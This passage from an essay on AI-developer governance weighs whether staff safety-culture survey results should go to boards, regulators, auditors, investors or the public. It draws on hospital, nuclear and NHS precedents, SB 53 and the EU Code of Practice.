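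Medicare's measure partly reflects this point. A hospital must follow at least four of seven listed practices. One of the seven is regular safety visits by leaders, which count only if the hospital has a way to follow up on what leaders find.

### The board

The board should see the results because some of the most important answers will be about the executives, and only the board can dismiss an executive. Directors also need figures that nobody has combined beforehand. The refinery data that reached BP's senior levels had already been combined.

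Directors work part-time, and few of them could say whether a result of 45% on a question about testing is alarming. Some are executives themselves or represent large investors. They will need someone who doesn't report to the chief executive to explain the results.

Which board sees the results also matters. CMS specifies the most senior board that is responsible for the individual hospital and has authority over its money. A safety committee doesn't count, and neither does a parent company's board that reviews only figures for the whole chain. The same problem arises for an AI developer inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet. A survey score for all of Alphabet would mostly describe people who never train or test a frontier model.

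In its measure, Medicare also asks that hospital boards spend at least 20% of their regular agenda on safety and learn of any confirmed serious harm within three business days. Putting a survey result on page 90 of a board pack would go against the intent of the measure, and probably wouldn't meet the 20% target either.

California already requires large AI developers to share similar information with their directors. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must give officers and directors the reports from their anonymous internal channel, and the company's responses, at least once a quarter. This duty does not cover officers or directors accused of wrongdoing in a report.

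The channel can't replace a survey. The law guarantees it only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so Daniel, who trains models, might not qualify. The channel also collects concerns only from people worried enough to file a report. But the quarterly meeting would be a good time to present survey results. If directors see that a team has filed no reports and that 60% of its members are afraid to file one, they will be less likely to assume the team has no concerns.

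Directors who avoid learning about a problem, for fear that knowing would make them liable, also take a legal risk. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who made no serious effort to monitor a critical risk or who ignored warnings. After the two 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware judge let such a claim against Boeing's directors go ahead in 2021, partly because no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million.

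### Regulators

A regulator can compare companies, which a board can't, and can act when a board doesn't. The EU's Code of Practice already gives one regulator a right to ask for documents. Under Measure 10.1 of the European Commission's text, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of four things for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies:

- the model's architecture
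- how the model fits into AI systems
- the safety tests and their results
- the safeguards

They must keep these for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their handling of systemic risk, so they can show the AI Office that they are following the Code.

Staff surveys aren't on the list. But Measure 8.3 counts them among the signs of a healthy risk culture, so a company that cited its survey as evidence of compliance would presumably have to provide it on request. A company that had never run a survey would have nothing to provide, which gives companies a small incentive not to run one.

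Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a company to publish a staff survey. The Code's publication rule, Measure 10.2, covers only summaries of a company's safety framework and of its reports on individual models, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. SB 53 doesn't mention staff surveys.

SB 53 offers a model for handling sensitive material from employees. Employees' reports to the state under the law are exempt from the California Public Records Act. From January 2027, the state's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about these reports. A regulator could treat survey results the same way.

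The drawback is that staff may become more guarded if a low score could bring an investigation. Nuclear regulators have handled this in two ways. In the British survey, the reports to each organisation were private, so a site could learn that it was below average without the public finding out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tougher on a plant that had already failed. After corrosion ate a deep cavity into the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, the Commission's 2004 restart order required annual outside assessments of the plant's safety culture for five years, with the results going to the Commission.

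The British approach suits a first survey, when nobody knows what a normal score is. The American one makes more sense for a company with a record of serious incidents.

### Outside auditors

An auditor can check that a company's summary matches the raw answers, that nobody dropped an awkward question, and that the reported response rate is correct. Staff may also trust a promise of confidentiality more if someone outside the company enforces it. But an auditor is one more party with access to the answers, and the company usually pays the auditor.

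The Code defines an "independent external" party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. The definition applies to people who evaluate models, but it would also work for surveys. A firm that earned half its income from one AI developer would not meet it.

An auditor can confirm that survey answers were reported accurately, but not that they were truthful. If 30% of testers hid their fear, the certified figure will be wrong even if the auditor makes no mistake. This is why the Davis-Besse order called for assessments of the plant and not just of a questionnaire.

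### Investors and courts

Shareholders lose money when a company has a disaster, and they elect the directors, so they have a fair claim to know if a third of the testers think the company skips its tests. But many employees who answer the survey are shareholders too, and publishing a bad score shortly before a stock market listing could cost an engineer more than a year's salary.

A survey can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose a company tells investors that it has a strong safety culture, while its board has a survey in which 35% of testers agree that they can object to a release. If the share price collapses after an accident, the survey will be among the first documents that investors' lawyers ask for. BP faced a similar lawsuit after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, when investors alleged, among other things, that it had overstated its progress on the Baker panel's safety recommendations.

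American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose information that a reasonable investor would consider important. Nobody seems to have tested in court whether poor staff survey results at an AI developer qualify. SB 53 more narrowly forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A doctored survey summary could break that rule. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions.

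Lawyers may advise a company not to ask questions whose answers could hurt it. Congress addressed a version of this problem in medicine with a 2005 law that lets hospitals send safety information to approved Patient Safety Organizations, which CMS describes as providing "confidentiality and privilege protections". Privilege means courts generally can't order a hospital to hand over the material. AI developers don't appear to have an equivalent. They could run the survey through their lawyers to keep it privileged, but sharing the results with staff would put that protection at risk.

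Privilege can also keep people whom the company harms from getting evidence they may need. A reasonable compromise would protect individual answers and comments, but not the overall figures or the company's record of what it did about them.

### The public

People outside these companies bear much of the risk, and unless the results are published they have no way to learn what ordinary staff think. Publication is possible on a large scale. England's National Health Service surveys its staff every year and publishes the results for each employer, so a patient or journalist can compare one hospital trust with another. In 2023, about 62% of respondents said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them in their organisation, and about half were confident the organisation would address their concern.

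Those answers suggest that not everyone felt obliged to flatter their employer. Some people may still have shaded their answers, though, and staff at AI developers may have more reason to do so because, unlike NHS nurses, they may own shares in their employer.

Publishing results also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Stafford Hospital gave some patients appallingly poor care between 2005 and 2009. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2013 that surveys had repeatedly shown that staff and patients were dissatisfied with how the trust was run, and that no effective action had followed. The survey results were available, but no one was required to respond to them.

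### What happens to answers when scores are public

Hospitals and ambulance services have gamed other published measures. In the early 2000s the British government gave NHS organisations star ratings that depended heavily on a few targets, including one for ambulances to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the limit.

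A manager can alter records like those alone, but changing a survey result requires the cooperation of the people who answer, which isn't always hard to get. In 2008 someone recorded staff at Kingston University in London urging psychology students to give favourable answers in a national satisfaction survey, arguing that a poor ranking would make their degrees worth less to employers. The university funding body removed the department's results that year. AI engineers with unsold shares have a similar reason to give favourable answers, since poor results could lower the value of those shares.

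No study appears to have measured how much hospital staff change their answers to a safety climate survey when the scores affect payment or a public rating. Researchers can't use Medicare's measure to find out, because it pays hospitals for reporting and doesn't collect their survey scores. Staff at AI developers could plausibly change their answers if their scores had similar consequences, but the size of the effect is unknown.

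Shading can mislead even when it is uncommon. Suppose that half of a company's engineers believe they could object to a release, and that one in five of the others says so anyway to protect the company. The published figure is 60%. The next year, the company is about to sell shares. The true figure has dropped to 40%, but now one in three of the others shades the answer, so the published figure is again 60% and doesn't show the decline.

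Shading also shrinks the perception gap, even if leaders and engineers are equally tempted to shade their answers, because more engineers disagree to begin with. If 90% of leaders and 50% of engineers truly agree, the gap is 40 points. If one in five of those who disagree in each group says they agree, the figures become 92% and 60%, and the gap falls to 32 points.

A company could measure how publication affects answers without deceiving anybody. Each engineer's form would mark half of the questions, chosen at random for each person, "for publication" and the other half "for the board only", and the company would keep to those labels. Suppose 600 engineers reply, and 52% agree that they could object to a release when that question is marked "for the board only", compared with 64% when it is marked "for publication". The difference of 12 points, give or take eight, would be the effect of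 publication. If the difference were close to zero, the main argument against publishing would be much weaker.

### Three designs

A company, or a regulator writing rules for several companies, has three realistic choices.

| Design | What it does well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Outsiders can compare companies and question by question changes; burying a result is very hard | Strongest reason to shade answers; most useful to hostile lawyers; small teams easier to identify |
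| Board and regulator only | Least pressure on staff; allows detailed tables | The public has to trust people who may do nothing |
| Published summary, verified by an outsider | Some public pressure, with the detail kept private | The company may choose flattering questions; some reason to shade remains |

Full publication is the best protection against a company that wants to hide something, and the NHS shows that staff can still be critical when the results are published. But the most important difference between AI developers and the NHS here is that AI developers' staff may stand to gain or lose a fortune, so full publication would be a poor choice for a first survey.

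Showing the results only to the board and a regulator would probably produce the most honest answers, but it works only if one of the two is willing to act. A board may share the executives' optimism, and a regulator may be short of staff or wary of fighting a powerful company. If neither acts, the public could discover after an accident that both had known about the problems for years.

A verified summary is the best of the three for now, provided that the company can't choose what goes in it after seeing the results. Suppose a survey has 20 questions, and 80% of answers are favourable on ten of them and 40% on the other ten. The average is 60%, but the company could publish five accurate figures of 80%, and an outside auditor would have to confirm every one. So the company should decide which questions to publish, and on what date, before anyone answers, and the auditor should release the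 summary even if the company changes its mind.

A short summary covering six questions would be enough. It would give each question's exact wording, the scores of leaders and of each large frontline group, and how many people were invited and how many replied. It should also include the worst result from the previous survey and what the company did about it, since Stafford's surveys were published without any requirement to include this. The board and regulator would get the full tables.

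The first company to publish would still be at a disadvantage. If it reports that 55% of its testers can object to a release, and its rivals report nothing, journalists will write about the 55%. The Future of Life Institute's mark of 70% for a similar question would make that figure look worse. Several developers could avoid this by starting together. In the first year, an outside body would publish only the combined figures and privately show each company how it compared, as the British nuclear survey did. From the second year, it would publish results by company name, after each company had had a chance to fix something.
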